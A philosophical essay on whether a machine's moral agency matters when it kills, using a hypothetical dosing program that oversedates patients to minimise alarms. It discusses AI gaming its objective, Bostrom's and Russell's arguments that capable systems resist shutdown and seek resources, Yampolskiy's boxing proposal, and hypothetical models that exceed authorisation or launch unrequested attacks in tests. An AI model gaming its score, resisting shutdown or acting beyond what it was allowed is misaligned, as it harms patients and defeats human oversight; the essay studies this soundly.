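# Capability and moral agency when a machine causes harm

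## The question and the distinctions it depends on

When a machine kills or injures someone, there may be no wrongful act in the ordinary sense, because nothing in the machine intended, understood or chose the harm. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about how much this matters. Some hold that what a machine can do should determine how people respond to it, whatever goes on inside it. Others hold that a killing by a moral agent is a different event from a death caused by a mechanism, and that the difference affects what others owe the victim and who must answer for the loss. Deaths and injuries caused by floods, animals and faulty boilers have long raised some of the same questions. Software that finds its own means to a goal makes the dispute harder to resolve, because it resembles a boiler in some respects and a murderer in others.

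Suppose a man on a hospital ward dies of a sedative overdose. The drug, the dose and the hour of death are the same in three versions of the case. In the first, a nurse wants him dead and turns up the infusion pump. In the second, a valve in the pump sticks open. In the third, a program controls the pump, and its developers score it on how few alarms go off. Over thousands of patients, the program has learned that heavily sedated people set off fewer alarms, so it sedates patients heavily, and this man stops breathing. We will call this the overdose case.

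The man and his family lose just as much in each version, but the death comes about differently. The nurse intended to kill him, while the valve simply failed. The program is harder to place. It had no malice toward the man, and perhaps nothing in it represented him as someone who could die, but it didn't malfunction either. It did what its training had shaped it to do, and it would do the same to the next patient with similar readings. It may also resemble the nurse in being able to find another method, which a stuck valve can't do. If the hospital locks the drug cupboard, the nurse may use a pillow, and a program that goes on training against the same score might find another way to keep the alarms quiet. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether that likeness matters morally or only to the engineers who have to fix the program.

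### Harm, wrongs, agents and patients

Harm is a setback to someone's interests, such as death, injury or loss, whatever caused it. A wrong is a breach of a moral duty, and only something that has duties can commit one. The philosopher Peter Asaro points out in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?* (2006) that people do not think of a hurricane as a moral agent even when it kills. All three versions of the overdose case involve harm, but only the nurse's version involves an obvious wrong. A wrong can also occur without physical harm. If a colleague had already swapped the sedative for saline, the nurse would have tried to kill the man but not physically harmed him.

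A moral agent is a being that has moral duties and can be blamed for breaching them. Kenneth Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, ties moral agency to accountability and reports that philosophers usually require two capacities for it, free choice and knowledge of right and wrong. A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally, so others can wrong it. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the standard example of a patient that is not an agent, a simple animal that can feel pain but cannot make justified choices. In the overdose case, the nurse and the man in the bed are each both an agent and a patient. The pump is neither, and we assume for now that the program is neither.

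Much of the writing on robots uses "agent" in a far weaker sense. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) calls anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, an "ethical impact agent". His example is a computerised watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. The dosing program is an agent of that kind. Moor reserves "full ethical agent" for beings with features such as consciousness, intentionality and free will, and normal adult humans are his prime examples.

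Two further terms describe what a system might do, without reference to duties. Capability is what a system can bring about if it tries or is directed to. Propensity is how likely it is to attempt a harmful action when it has the chance. Every nurse on the ward has the capability to kill the man, since each has a key to the drug cupboard and knows how to set the pump, but only one has the propensity. The program's capability depends on the pump's maximum rate, and its propensity comes from the alarm score. A system can therefore have a strong propensity to do something lethal without any ill will. The distinction between capability and propensity complicates the slogan that capability alone should govern the response, because a hospital that followed the slogan literally would treat all its nurses alike. Someone who thinks moral agency is irrelevant may still want to know about propensity.

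### Causing a harm, being to blame for it and having to answer for it

The word "responsible" covers several relations a person can have to a harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. That person caused the explosion but may not be to blame for it. A young child can also cause an outcome without meeting the general requirements for moral responsibility.

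These examples illustrate two ways of escaping blame, which philosophers call excuse and exemption. An excuse shows that a responsible agent did not, on this occasion, disregard anyone. A nurse who gives the fatal dose because the pharmacy mislabelled the bag has an excuse, but the family can still demand care from that nurse. An exemption applies to a being from whom nobody can reasonably demand better conduct in the first place. If the dosing program escapes blame, it does so by exemption, so whether it had good reasons for the overdose is irrelevant.

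Blameworthiness means being a fitting target of blame for what one did. *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* (2020) lists five conditions that philosophers have thought necessary for it: moral agency, causality, knowledge, freedom and wrongdoing. The murderous nurse meets all five. The valve meets only the causal one, and so does the program if, as the paper holds, AI is not a moral agent. Its developers are moral agents and act freely, but the paper finds it harder to establish causality and knowledge in their case, because a system that learns can behave in ways that its makers did not predict. A developer who chose the alarm score may not have known that it would reward deep sedation. But if a ward sister warned her and she released the program anyway, the program's version of the story does contain a wrong, committed by the developer rather than the program.

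Answerability is the duty of a person or body to explain a harm, repair it or pay for it, whether or not they are to blame. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), the philosopher Maximilian Kiener defends a version of this idea using Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener claims that a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. The driver meets both conditions, so he owes the child's parents an acknowledgement of his part, some account of the care he took, and perhaps an apology. If he dismissed the death as bad luck, people could rightly blame him for that response, though still not for the accident.

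Kiener offers this as the best explanation of such cases but says it isn't conclusive. David Shoemaker, whom he cites as an opponent, argues that the driver is not answerable, because the accident reflects nothing in the driver's judgement. Kiener's notion of answerability is also narrower than the one defined above, since it covers explaining and acknowledging but not payment. He distinguishes it from strict liability, the legal rule under which someone may have to pay or face conviction however careful they were. Still, the example is hard to dismiss. A nurse who checked the pump properly, connected it, and came back to find the man dead is in much the same position as the driver, and few people would think well of her if she told the family that it had nothing to do with her.

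It is less clear who is in that position when the program gives the dose. If nobody meets the conditions for blame but somebody still seems to deserve it, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

### Two readings of the question

The phrase "a process not recognised as a morally wrong act" leaves open who fails to do the recognising.

The ignorance reading is that the machine does not recognise that what it does is wrong, perhaps because it is missing facts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, classes a harmful output as a "mistake" when the system did not know that it would lead to harmful consequences that the developer did not intend. The paper lists missing context as one source of mistakes, since a system with access only to digital records may lack information that any human in its place would have. The dosing program made a mistake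 in this sense if nothing in it connected deep sedation with death.

But suppose the program did predict the death, and the prediction didn't affect its choice because the score counted only alarms. It would then have represented the consequence correctly without recognising anything wrong with it. This overdose falls outside the DeepMind definition, which depends on knowledge of consequences, but still falls under the ignorance reading, which depends on knowledge of right and wrong. The distinction matters in practice because better clinical data might help a program that could not predict the death, but would not help one that predicted it and gave it no weight.

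On the status reading, the people judging the event don't think the process can be morally wrong, because no moral agent performed it. They don't ask whether the valve realised what it was doing. Giving the valve more information or better sensors would not make its sticking morally wrong.

Being able to recognise an act as wrong is different from having a duty not to do it, though the two are easily confused. A nurse who kills patients, sincerely believing that she is being kind, does not recognise her act as wrong. She still breaches her duty not to kill them, even if her confusion lessens the blame. A machine's failure to know that an act was wrong therefore does not establish that nothing wrong happened. A program might also accurately label every lethal dose "wrong" and have no duties of its own, so the ability to tell right from wrong does not by itself establish that something is a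 moral agent.

People don't keep to the status reading in ordinary speech. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) separates functional badness, such as glitches and errors, from moral badness, which it defines as a negative judgement that a machine has violated moral norms, whether or not the machine has moral agency. A relative who complains that the program treated the man like furniture is making a moral judgement of this kind. In the stricter vocabulary, the program did harm but committed no wrong. The complaint still makes sense because the program's conduct fell short of norms about how to treat a sick man.

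### The responses at issue

People who ask how to respond to such a death may mean any of six things: preventing a repeat, stopping the machine, compensating, apologising, blaming or punishing. These responses require very different things of whoever or whatever did the harm.

How to prevent a repeat depends on what caused the death. The hospital keeps the murderous nurse away from patients, or replaces the stuck valve and inspects others from the same batch, or has the developers train the program on a different score. Asaro argues that a robot ethic should primarily keep robots from doing harm, and only secondarily resolve their moral status. Many precautions need no theory of what the system understands. The DeepMind paper describes a "shield", a separate check that verifies each action as safe before it takes effect in the physical world, and mentions an AI system for cooling data centres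 that used a shield among other safeguards. A hard dose limit enforced by the pump would be a crude shield. It would have stopped the nurse's overdose and the program's, though probably not the one caused by the valve.

Stopping the machine usually means switching it off. Moor sees little difficulty here, because robots that are not full ethical agents would have no rights, and people could hold them causally responsible and then repair them. But lacking full ethical agency may not rule out having rights, if Müller is right that animals have rights without having responsibilities. Switching a machine off could wrong it only if it is a moral patient, and nobody supposes that the pump is one.

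Compensation requires a loss and someone with a duty to make up for it, and the man's family may have lost his income in all three versions. An apology requires someone who can own up to the harm. The nurse or the head of the company that made the valve could apologize, but a message of regret on the pump's display would express only the regret of whoever wrote it.

The state of mind behind an act matters most for blame. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson observed that people resent a malicious injury in a way that they would not resent the same injury done by accident. He called such responses to the will that another person shows reactive attitudes. People take what he called the objective attitude towards beings who cannot take part in ordinary relationships, and treat them as something to manage, cure or train. Engineers would approach the dosing program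 in much the same way. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, nevertheless find some reason to extend blame to AI, because blaming it can serve important functions that blaming humans serves.

Philosophers divide over punishment in a similar way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moritz Schlick thought in 1930 that asking who is responsible is only asking where to apply a motive so that punishment achieves its goal. On that view, retraining the program with a heavy penalty for overdoses begins to look like punishment. Himma holds that censure and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can feel emotions such as pride and shame, and on this view the retraining is a repair.

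The claim that capability alone should govern may therefore hold for only some of these responses. It is most plausible for dose limits, locks and off switches, which a hospital needs wherever anything on the ward can deliver a fatal dose. It is little help with compensation, because we can know how much damage a program can do without knowing who should pay for it. It seems entirely wrong for blame, because the innocent nurses could have done everything that the murderer did. A defender of the claim can reply that blame is worth having only for its effects, and the argument is then about whether that is true.

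### The main positions

People who put outcomes first would judge all three deaths by the harm done, and every precaution against another death by the harm it prevented. *The AI Responsibility Dilemma*, a forum post, objects to assigning moral responsibility by an AI system's "intellect" and "will" because developers could then escape liability through clever design. It argues that developers' only instruction should be to save as many lives as possible. By this standard, the dosing program may be the most alarming of the three causes of death, since it can run in more wards than any nurse could visit.

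Another position is that moral terms can apply to what a machine does even if the machine has no mind. Its defenders say that a machine's act can be evil without any intention behind it in the machine. They call this artificial evil and place it alongside natural evil, such as earthquakes, and moral evil, such as murder.

Opponents of both hold that the nurse wronged the man in a way that no valve or program could. They argue that she violated a duty to him by killing him, and that his family has a complaint against her that even a thorough engineering report would not resolve.

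A mixed view is also possible. Precautions would depend on capability and propensity, and blame and punishment on moral agency. People and organisations would have a duty to explain the death and pay for it even when none of them is at fault.

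## The case for responding to capability alone

People who put outcomes first can set out their argument in five steps.

1. A victim loses the same thing whatever kind of process caused the loss.
2. How much harm a machine will do in future depends on what it can do and what it tends to do.
3. Whether the machine is a moral agent changes neither the loss already suffered nor, once we know what the machine can and tends to do, the harm to come.
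4. A response to a harmful machine should aim to reduce harm.
5. So the response should ignore whether the machine is a moral agent.

In the overdose case, nothing can undo the man's death, and what the hospital needs to know next is whether another patient will die.

The argument holds that moral agency makes no difference to future harm once capability and propensity are known. If a hospital knew exactly what a nurse or a program could do, and how often it would try, knowing whether it was a moral agent would not help the hospital predict future deaths. A conscience can stop a nurse from killing, but it does so by lowering her propensity to kill, which is already included in the argument.

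In practice nobody knows that much, so moral agency might still be a clue to propensity. In *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior*, St Amant, Brewer and Fields (2018) imagine a man, John, who acts freely and can tell right from wrong but is incapable of caring about anything. They would worry about having him around even if he had always been a model citizen. This example is compatible with the argument, since the worry is about what John might do, but it leaves open whether moral understanding would make a machine safer.

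### Prevention before moral status

Asaro's view that a robot ethic should first of all prevent harm fits this argument. He observes that many automatic systems in medicine, manufacturing and aviation already override their users when an instruction looks dangerous, without recognising what is at stake. He also thinks that a self-driving car may need no ethical theory, because nobody should get hurt if it is well designed for the roads it uses and works as intended.

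But Asaro doesn't hold that capability alone should govern the response. He thinks robot ethics also has the practical aim of making sure that people take responsibility for what they do, and he fears that they will escape it if they start treating robots as moral agents too soon. A hospital that blamed the dosing program, for example, might stop asking who chose the alarm score. The five steps leave out this reason for ignoring a robot's supposed agency.

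The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (2013) that people need machines that are "inherently safe and law abiding", not machines that debate right and wrong. In his view, a machine that matched human moral performance would sometimes act immorally, as humans do, and no single ethical code could satisfy everyone. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who would rather have capable robots that obey a shared law than robots with the "right" values.

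Yampolskiy proposes restricting what a machine can reach and what it can tell people. He would keep a very capable system in a sealed environment and ask it only "safe questions", ones that a person could have answered without it. His example is a scientist with two equally promising cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to test. She asks the machine which to try first. A good answer could save three years, but she might have picked the same cure by luck. The answer also fits into a single bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message. The precaution works the same way whether the machine is wicked, indifferent or mindless.

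In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, Yampolskiy compared this approach to product design, in which the designer's only concern is product liability. He would let a military drone find possible targets but leave the decision to fire to a human. Muehlhauser objected that such constraints may be enough for limited systems, but that fully autonomous machines with general intelligence will need to have the same goals as people. Yampolskiy agreed that safety engineering works only for systems that are not fully autonomous, and said that nobody should build fully autonomous ones. His concession limits the approach considerably. A dose limit in the pump works whatever the program's objective is, but only if the program can't get round the limit, so the objective matters more as systems get better at getting round limits.

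Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist sceptical about AI, gives the purest version of the argument in Edge's *The Myth Of AI*. He imagines that someone has invented a cheap assassination drone that anyone can print. In one scenario, disaffected teenagers or terrorists send out swarms of these drones to kill people at random. In another, a self-directed AI program takes over the printers and does the same. Lanier thinks the difference matters little, and adds that a random process could pose an equivalent problem. "The part that causes the problem is the actuator," he says, meaning the part that acts on the physical world. He thinks society has to find a way to control the drones, and regards talk about the algorithm behind them as a distraction.

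Lanier is right that controls on drones would help in every version, but the teenagers, the program and the random process would react differently to those controls. Police can arrest teenagers, or someone can talk them out of it. If police seize the first printers, a program with a goal might look for new ones, but a random process won't. A government that looked only at the drones would not know which of these problems it had.

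### Competence without malice

In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) explains how a machine could do great harm without ill will. He counts a machine as intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives, a definition that doesn't require consciousness, feeling or moral understanding. In his view, the danger comes from a mismatch between the objective people gave the machine and what they care about.

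Russell described the mechanism in a reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks and others. If a system optimises a function of several variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values, and one of those may be something that people care about. The reply appears in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), an essay from MIRI, a research institute that works on the risks of advanced AI.

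The dosing program fits this description. A ward has many variables, including how deeply each patient is sedated, how well each one is breathing and how many alarms go off, but the score depends only on the alarms. An extra milligram of sedative improves the score if it prevents an alarm. The score does not limit the dose unless a dying patient sets off more alarms than deep sedation prevents.

Russell added that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself running and to acquire resources, because both help with whatever task it has. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar point in *Superintelligence* (2014) about a machine whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi. In many situations it would have reason to gather unlimited physical resources and, if possible, to eliminate threats to itself. People who wanted to switch it off would be such a threat. MIRI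 notes that Bostrom takes no position on whether a superintelligent machine would be conscious. He also says his concerns do not depend on whether it has "true intentionality", roughly whether its states are really about anything.

Bostrom's machine is hypothetical, but much simpler software has already done damage without malice. In 2012, defective code in Knight Capital's trading algorithms led to millions of automated trading decisions in forty-five minutes and cost the firm $440 million before tax. The programmers had not intended the losses, and the algorithms were simply executing trades efficiently.

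Russell's example is the software that selects what people see on social media. He writes that it isn't particularly intelligent but influences billions of people. A designer who tells such an algorithm to maximise clicks may expect it to learn what users like, but it can get more clicks by changing users so that their clicks become easier to predict. Russell says that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he includes the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. That is a lot to attribute to one mechanism, but the example still shows that capability depends on reach as well as intelligence. For example, a mediocre dosing program used in a thousand hospitals may be able to kill more people than a brilliant one used in a single ward.

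### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding. In his Chinese room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for handling Chinese symbols and produces answers that a Chinese speaker would accept. The man understands none of the answers, and Searle held that a computer is in the same position.

In *What Your Computer Can't Know* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book for the New York Review of Books, Searle took the fear to be that superintelligent computers will set out on their own to destroy us. He argued that they would need real malicious motivation to do so, that real motivation requires consciousness, and that computers have no consciousness. He concluded that the prospect of such machines killing us "all by themselves" is "not a real danger".

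Searle ruled out only harm that originates with the machine. He accepted that unconscious computers can fly aeroplanes and drive cars, and he found it easy to imagine a conscious programmer making robots that kill every human in sight. Peter Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, reads him as allowing that people can misuse computers, as they can misuse fire or nuclear reactions.

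The dosing program is hard to fit into this scheme. By Searle's standards it has no motives, yet nobody programmed it to kill or misused it in any ordinary sense. Its developers wanted fewer alarms. The man died because of a method that the program learned in training and that no conscious mind chose.

In *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, Olle Häggström grants for the sake of argument that Searle is right about consciousness. Searle had admitted that a computer program could in principle duplicate all the outward behavior a human brain produces. Such a duplicate would need internal structures that function as beliefs and desires do. Häggström calls these z-beliefs and z-desires, where "z" stands for zombie, the philosophers' name for something that behaves like a person but experiences nothing. A human being can form a new desire to wipe out humanity, so the duplicate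 could form a new z-desire to do the same.

For readers who find brain duplicates too speculative, Häggström gives the example of a chess program that plays fast games against versions of itself and keeps the settings that win. The program may end up assigning a high value to doubling its rooks on the c-file when the pawns stand in a certain way, though no programmer specified this. According to Searle, the program has no desire to put the rooks there, but its opponent still has to deal with them.

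The chess example shows that a machine can acquire aims that nobody gave it, and act on them, without having real desires. Searle inferred that the danger was unreal because the desires were unreal, and the example shows that this conclusion doesn't follow. It doesn't show that any machine will acquire the aim of killing people. Showing that would require further assumptions about what machines will be able to do and what their objectives will leave out.

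Bill Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, makes the reply more bluntly, arguing that the danger of AI is in its behaviour and that whether the machine is conscious is irrelevant. He accuses Searle of having things backwards, and quotes Searle's remark that inner mental processes matter, not external behaviour. This is slightly unfair, because Searle was discussing attempts to build an artificial brain, and anyone trying to reproduce thinking does have to care about what goes on inside. But the remark is a bad guide to whether a machine might kill someone.

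A person can agree with Searle about minds and still worry about what machines can do. Searle's review also covered a book by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books. Floridi agreed that digital systems cannot think or know, but said the pressing problem was what our environments are gradually enabling them to achieve. Searle's published answer dealt with Floridi's theory of information and did not address this point.

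Searle could reply that only a conscious being could plan well enough to threaten humanity. MIRI accepts that nobody understands consciousness well enough to rule this out. But the reply is little reassurance, because a machine that became capable enough would be conscious, and might have the real desires that Searle thought it lacked. The reply is also hard to reconcile with his admission that an unconscious program could duplicate all of a brain's outward behaviour.

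Searle may still be right about how to describe the harm. If the dosing program has no beliefs or desires, it did not murder the man, and it makes little sense to resent it. Häggström calls the z prefix "utterly inconsequential". He has shown that it makes no difference to how dangerous a machine is, but a z-intention to kill might not deserve the same blame as an intention to kill.

### Why propensity has to be added

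MIRI asks readers to imagine being trapped on a human-sized chessboard while Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov, steers a robotic knight that can crush them. They would care about which outcomes Deep Blue tends to promote (its propensity) and how good it is at promoting them (its capability), not about whether it meets some definition of a chess player. A calculation with invented numbers shows why we need to know both.

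Suppose that system A attempts harm in 0.1% of its opportunities and succeeds in 90% of its attempts, while system B attempts harm in 5% of its opportunities and succeeds in 20% of its attempts. The expected number of harms per opportunity is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds, which is 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009 for A and 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 for B. System B would be expected to cause about 11 times as many harms per opportunity, although A is 4.5 times as likely to succeed when it tries. A hospital that could guard against only one of them, and chose by capability, would guard against A, the less dangerous system.

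The calculation counts every harm equally. Russell explains that early mathematicians handled a similar problem in gambling by multiplying each probability by the amount at stake. A 5% chance of winning $100 has an expected value of $5, while a 20% chance of winning $10 has an expected value of $2. If each of A's successes killed twenty patients and each of B's killed one, A would cause 0.018 deaths per opportunity and B 0.01, so A would become the more dangerous system.

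Capability also matters more if a malicious person can get hold of the system. The attempt rates above apply when nobody is urging A or B to cause harm, and someone who gives either system harmful instructions may raise its attempt rate to 100%.

| | Attempts per opportunity | Successes per attempt | Harms per million opportunities | Harms per million if someone directs an attempt every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
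| System A | 0.1% | 90% | 900 | 900,000 |
| System B | 5% | 20% | 10,000 | 200,000 |

If the systems always obey malicious users, A becomes the more dangerous of the two once those users control more than about 1.3% of the opportunities. A company that can't keep such users out therefore has good reason to worry about capability, even if its system rarely attempts harm unprompted.

It is also easier to demonstrate a capability than to rule out a propensity. One success in a test proves that a system can do something, but a tester who gave system A a thousand opportunities would have a 37% chance of seeing no harmful attempt. The tester would need about 3,000 trials without an attempt to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.1%, and even then the system might behave differently outside the test. When nobody knows a system's propensity, it is reasonable to base precautions on its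 capability, much as hospitals lock up dangerous drugs without first trying to identify which staff would use them to harm patients.

A company deciding whether to release an AI model can use both kinds of evidence. Suppose tests show that a model is exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems. The company might release it but let only a small group of trusted testers use its full hacking abilities. That restriction would make sense even if the model never attempted anything harmful on its own, because it would keep those abilities away from people who might misuse them.

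Now suppose another model is no more skilled but, in the company's tests, keeps doing things its users have not authorised. This is evidence about propensity. Choosing users carefully would help less here, because the model might overstep even when they meant no harm. The company would have reason to delay release until the model behaved differently.

Some tests would measure capability and propensity together. Testers might put two models in a simulated computer network and find that the older one completes an attack nobody requested in 6% of runs and the newer one in 12%. The older model might have attempted an attack in 20% of its runs and succeeded in 30% of those attempts. The newer one could have reached 12% by attempting attacks twice as often or by succeeding twice as often, and testers could not tell which from the totals. The remedy depends on the cause. Retraining might make a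 model less likely to attempt attacks, while a company worried about skill would pay more attention to who can use the model and what it can reach.

The company could choose its precautions without deciding whether any of these models was a moral agent. "Capability alone" is a poor slogan for the argument, but these calculations don't require its defenders to consider moral agency.

### Defensive force

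Moral agency might seem least relevant when something is about to kill a person and there is only time to stop it. Suppose that a hiker at the foot of a cliff can save her life only by destroying whatever is coming towards her. It might be a falling boulder or a charging bear. It might also be a man blown off the cliff by the wind, who will crush her but survive if she does nothing, or a man who is attacking her because he wants her dead. Each will kill her unless she acts, so the capability argument would apply equally to all of them.

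Nobody thinks the hiker wrongs the boulder by blowing it up, and few people would deny her the right to kill the murderous attacker. The case of the falling man is much harder. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *Self-Defense* (1991) that the hiker may kill him because he will violate her right not to be killed if he lands on her, even though he is not at fault and is not even doing anything. Like the capability argument, Thomson's view makes fault and agency irrelevant to whether someone may kill in self-defence. But Thomson bases the permission on the hiker's right, and she did not think people may kill innocent bystanders to save themselves.

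Michael Otsuka replied in *Killing the Innocent in Self-Defense* (1994) that a falling man can no more violate someone's rights than a falling stone can, because the man isn't exercising any agency. Otsuka concluded that killing the man is as hard to justify as killing an innocent bystander to save oneself, and that the hiker may not do it.

In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (2005), Jeff McMahan argues that a person's liability to defensive force depends on whether they are morally responsible for an unjust threat, even if they are not to blame for it. By "liable" he means that using such force would not wrong the person. His example is a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control through bad luck and heads for a pedestrian. The driver is liable because he chose to do something he knew carried a small risk to others, so the pedestrian may kill him if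 necessary. The falling man made no such choice, and McMahan does not regard him as liable.

If Otsuka or McMahan is right, moral agency can affect what the hiker may do even when the threats are equally deadly and certain. But they disagree with Thomson about what the hiker owes to the man she would kill, and she owes nothing to a boulder. A nurse who smashes an infusion pump to stop a fatal dose likewise owes nothing to the pump or its program, provided that neither has interests. She doesn't have to show that the program was responsible for the threat or was about to violate the patient's rights, but she does have to consider other people, for example whether the same pump is delivering a drug that keeps the next patient alive. If smashing the pump would endanger no one else, the threat is enough to justify it, and all three philosophers could agree that she should do it.

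That answer holds only if the machine has no interests of its own. Yampolskiy argues that machines should not have rights because they can't feel pain or, he adds less controversially, because people can design them not to feel anything. But in the same paper he says that a machine with general intelligence might have a consciousness comparable to ours, and he gives its possible suffering as one reason why research towards such machines is unethical. His argument against rights would not apply to a machine that could suffer.

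If a machine could suffer, that might change how people should defend themselves against it. MIRI uses bears to argue that consciousness has little to do with safety. We can predict what a bear will do without knowing whether it is conscious, and it's not obvious that finding out would change our safety rules, though it would affect how we ought to treat bears for their own sake. But safety rules also cover what to do to the bear. A ranger who thinks bears can suffer has a reason to carry tranquilliser darts as well as a rifle, and to use a dart when it would work. Similarly, people who thought a dangerous program might be a moral patient would have a reason to pause it and keep a copy if that would stop the threat as surely as deleting it.

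Sometimes destroying the machine would be the only way to save the victim. If the machine's interests counted for about as much as a bear's, the victim's life would probably outweigh them, and it would not matter that a bear is never morally responsible for a threat. If its interests counted for as much as a person's, the machine would be in the falling man's position, and on Otsuka's and McMahan's views it would be wrong to destroy it merely because it was dangerous. If it were also a moral agent and responsible for the threat, then on McMahan's view it could be liable, like the driver, and destroying it would not wrong it. Moral agency would then leave the machine with less protection than an equally sentient machine that was not an agent.

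### Whether every response aims to reduce harm

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that a response to harm should aim only to reduce harm. This seems natural to writers whose subject is precautions, such as Yampolskiy, who asked how engineers should design machines, and Russell and Bostrom, who asked what people should fear from them. It is far less natural when someone has died and people have to decide how to respond.

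Suppose the murderous nurse has a stroke the day after the overdose and permanently loses the capability to hurt anyone. A hospital that cared only about reducing harm could then leave her alone, unless it wanted to deter other nurses. Few people would think the matter ended there. The family might still want her to admit what she did, and they would still be without the man's income. Making the hospital pay, whether or not it was at fault, might encourage it to take more care, but the family needs the money even if paying them prevents no further deaths.

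A defender of the argument can reply that blame is valuable only for its effects. But then we should place blame wherever it has the best effects. St Amant and colleagues point out, for example, that when one robot does something bad, engineers ordinarily update the others too, to make such acts less likely. They argue that if the robots were moral agents, this would amount to blaming some of them for what they would have done in other circumstances.

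Few people would object if a hospital inspected every valve from the same batch as the one that stuck. But suppose psychologists found that forty other nurses shared the murderer's rare temperament, and that each was slightly more likely than average to harm a patient. A policy aimed only at reducing harm might bar all forty from the wards. They could fairly complain that the hospital was treating them like valves, since most of them would never have hurt anyone.

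## The view that a machine's acts can be evil without a mind

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders hold in *Artificial Evil and the Foundation of Computer Ethics* (2001) that what a machine does can be evil even if the machine has no mind and deserves no blame. Their view gives a hospital a reason to use moral words about the dosing program instead of only calling it dangerous.

### Natural, moral and artificial evil

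Philosophers traditionally distinguish moral evil, such as torture, which comes from agents who are responsible for what they do, from natural evil, such as an earthquake, which comes from sources that nobody can hold responsible. Floridi and Sanders point out that technology keeps moving the boundary between the two. Past generations could do little about smallpox, but Floridi and Sanders would count any future death from it as a moral evil, because people now have the means to prevent it.

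They think that computers also produce a new kind of evil. One example is a monitor that restarts during surgery because its software is not fully compatible with other programs in use, which puts the patient at greater risk until it comes back on. In their view, people who call this a "technical incident" are only admitting that they don't know how to classify it. They propose calling the new kind "artificial evil", and they classify evils by whether the source is natural or made by people and whether it controls its own behaviour. The table adds the overdose case to their examples.

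| Source of the evil | Examples | Kind of evil |
|---|---|---|
| Natural, controls its own behaviour, responsible | The murderous nurse | Moral |
| Natural, controls its own behaviour, not responsible | An animal | Natural |
| Natural, does not control its own behaviour | A flood | Natural |
| Artificial, controls its own behaviour | A robot, the dosing program | Artificial |
| Artificial, does not control its own behaviour | Pollution, the stuck valve | Artificial, but reducible to moral evil |

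On their definition, an action is evil if it does or could severely and unnecessarily damage the welfare of whoever receives it. The definition doesn't mention intentions. The program's overdose is evil, but a surgeon's incision is not, because the damage is necessary. An agent is evil only in a derivative sense, when it regularly produces evil actions.

The two authors prefer "damage" to "harm" because they want to include software and data among the things that can suffer evil. On their view, a virus that deletes useful files would do evil to the files. Readers who doubt this can still accept the rest of the account, since everyone agrees that the man in the hospital bed has a welfare.

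The obvious objection is that artificial evil is only indirect moral evil. The developers made the program, so they should answer for what it does, much as a divine creator might have to answer for earthquakes. Floridi and Sanders accept this for things like pollution, which depend directly on what people do. They prefer to compare machines that control their own behaviour to children. Parents may deserve part of the blame for what a child does, but the guilt for a child's wrongs does not normally pass to them. Floridi and Sanders add that someone who hands over a coin isn't responsible for decisions that other people make by tossing it.

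Neither comparison helps the developers much. Parents become less responsible for their children's acts as the children become able to answer for themselves, which the dosing program will never be able to do. Parents also don't give a child a single score to maximise. Anyone who gave a ward a coin for choosing doses would bear much of the responsibility for any harm that followed.

### What makes something an agent

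In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Floridi and Sanders ask when a machine counts as a source of good or evil in its own right. They begin with the level of abstraction, a choice of what to observe about a thing. An owner might describe a car by its anti-theft device, a mechanic by the state of its engine, and an insurer by its market value. All three descriptions can be accurate. They claim that whether something is an agent also depends on the level at which we describe it.

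If we observed only that things have effects, a person and an earthquake would look alike. They therefore require an agent to have three further properties:

- **Interactivity:** it responds to its environment and acts on it.
- **Autonomy:** it can change its own state without an immediate stimulus from outside.
- **Adaptability:** its experience can change the rules by which it changes state.

The dosing program is interactive because it takes in readings and gives out doses. It is autonomous if it can alter a dose without waiting for a new reading, and it is adaptive because treating thousands of patients has changed how it sets doses.

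The main illustration for this view is Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie built from matchboxes. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position, and each box contains coloured beads that stand for possible moves. Menace moves by a random draw from the box for the current position. After a defeat, the operator removes the beads for the moves it made, and after a win he adds more of them. Eventually it never loses. Someone who watches a whole tournament can see that Menace learns, which isn't visible in a single game. Someone who can look inside the boxes sees only that the number of beads determines the next move. So Menace is an agent only at the level of the tournament.

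Floridi and Sanders imagine hospital security footage of two figures, H and W, treating a patient. Both respond to her condition, make their own decisions and revise their methods as they learn. H kills her and W cures her. One is human and the other is artificial, but the footage doesn't show which. They argue that if the behaviour in the footage is enough for the human to count as a moral agent, it is enough for the machine too. By their definition, a moral agent is any agent that can cause moral good or evil, whether or not it has duties. This is close to Moor's "ethical impact agent", though Moor's example of a computerised watch would fail their test of adaptability.

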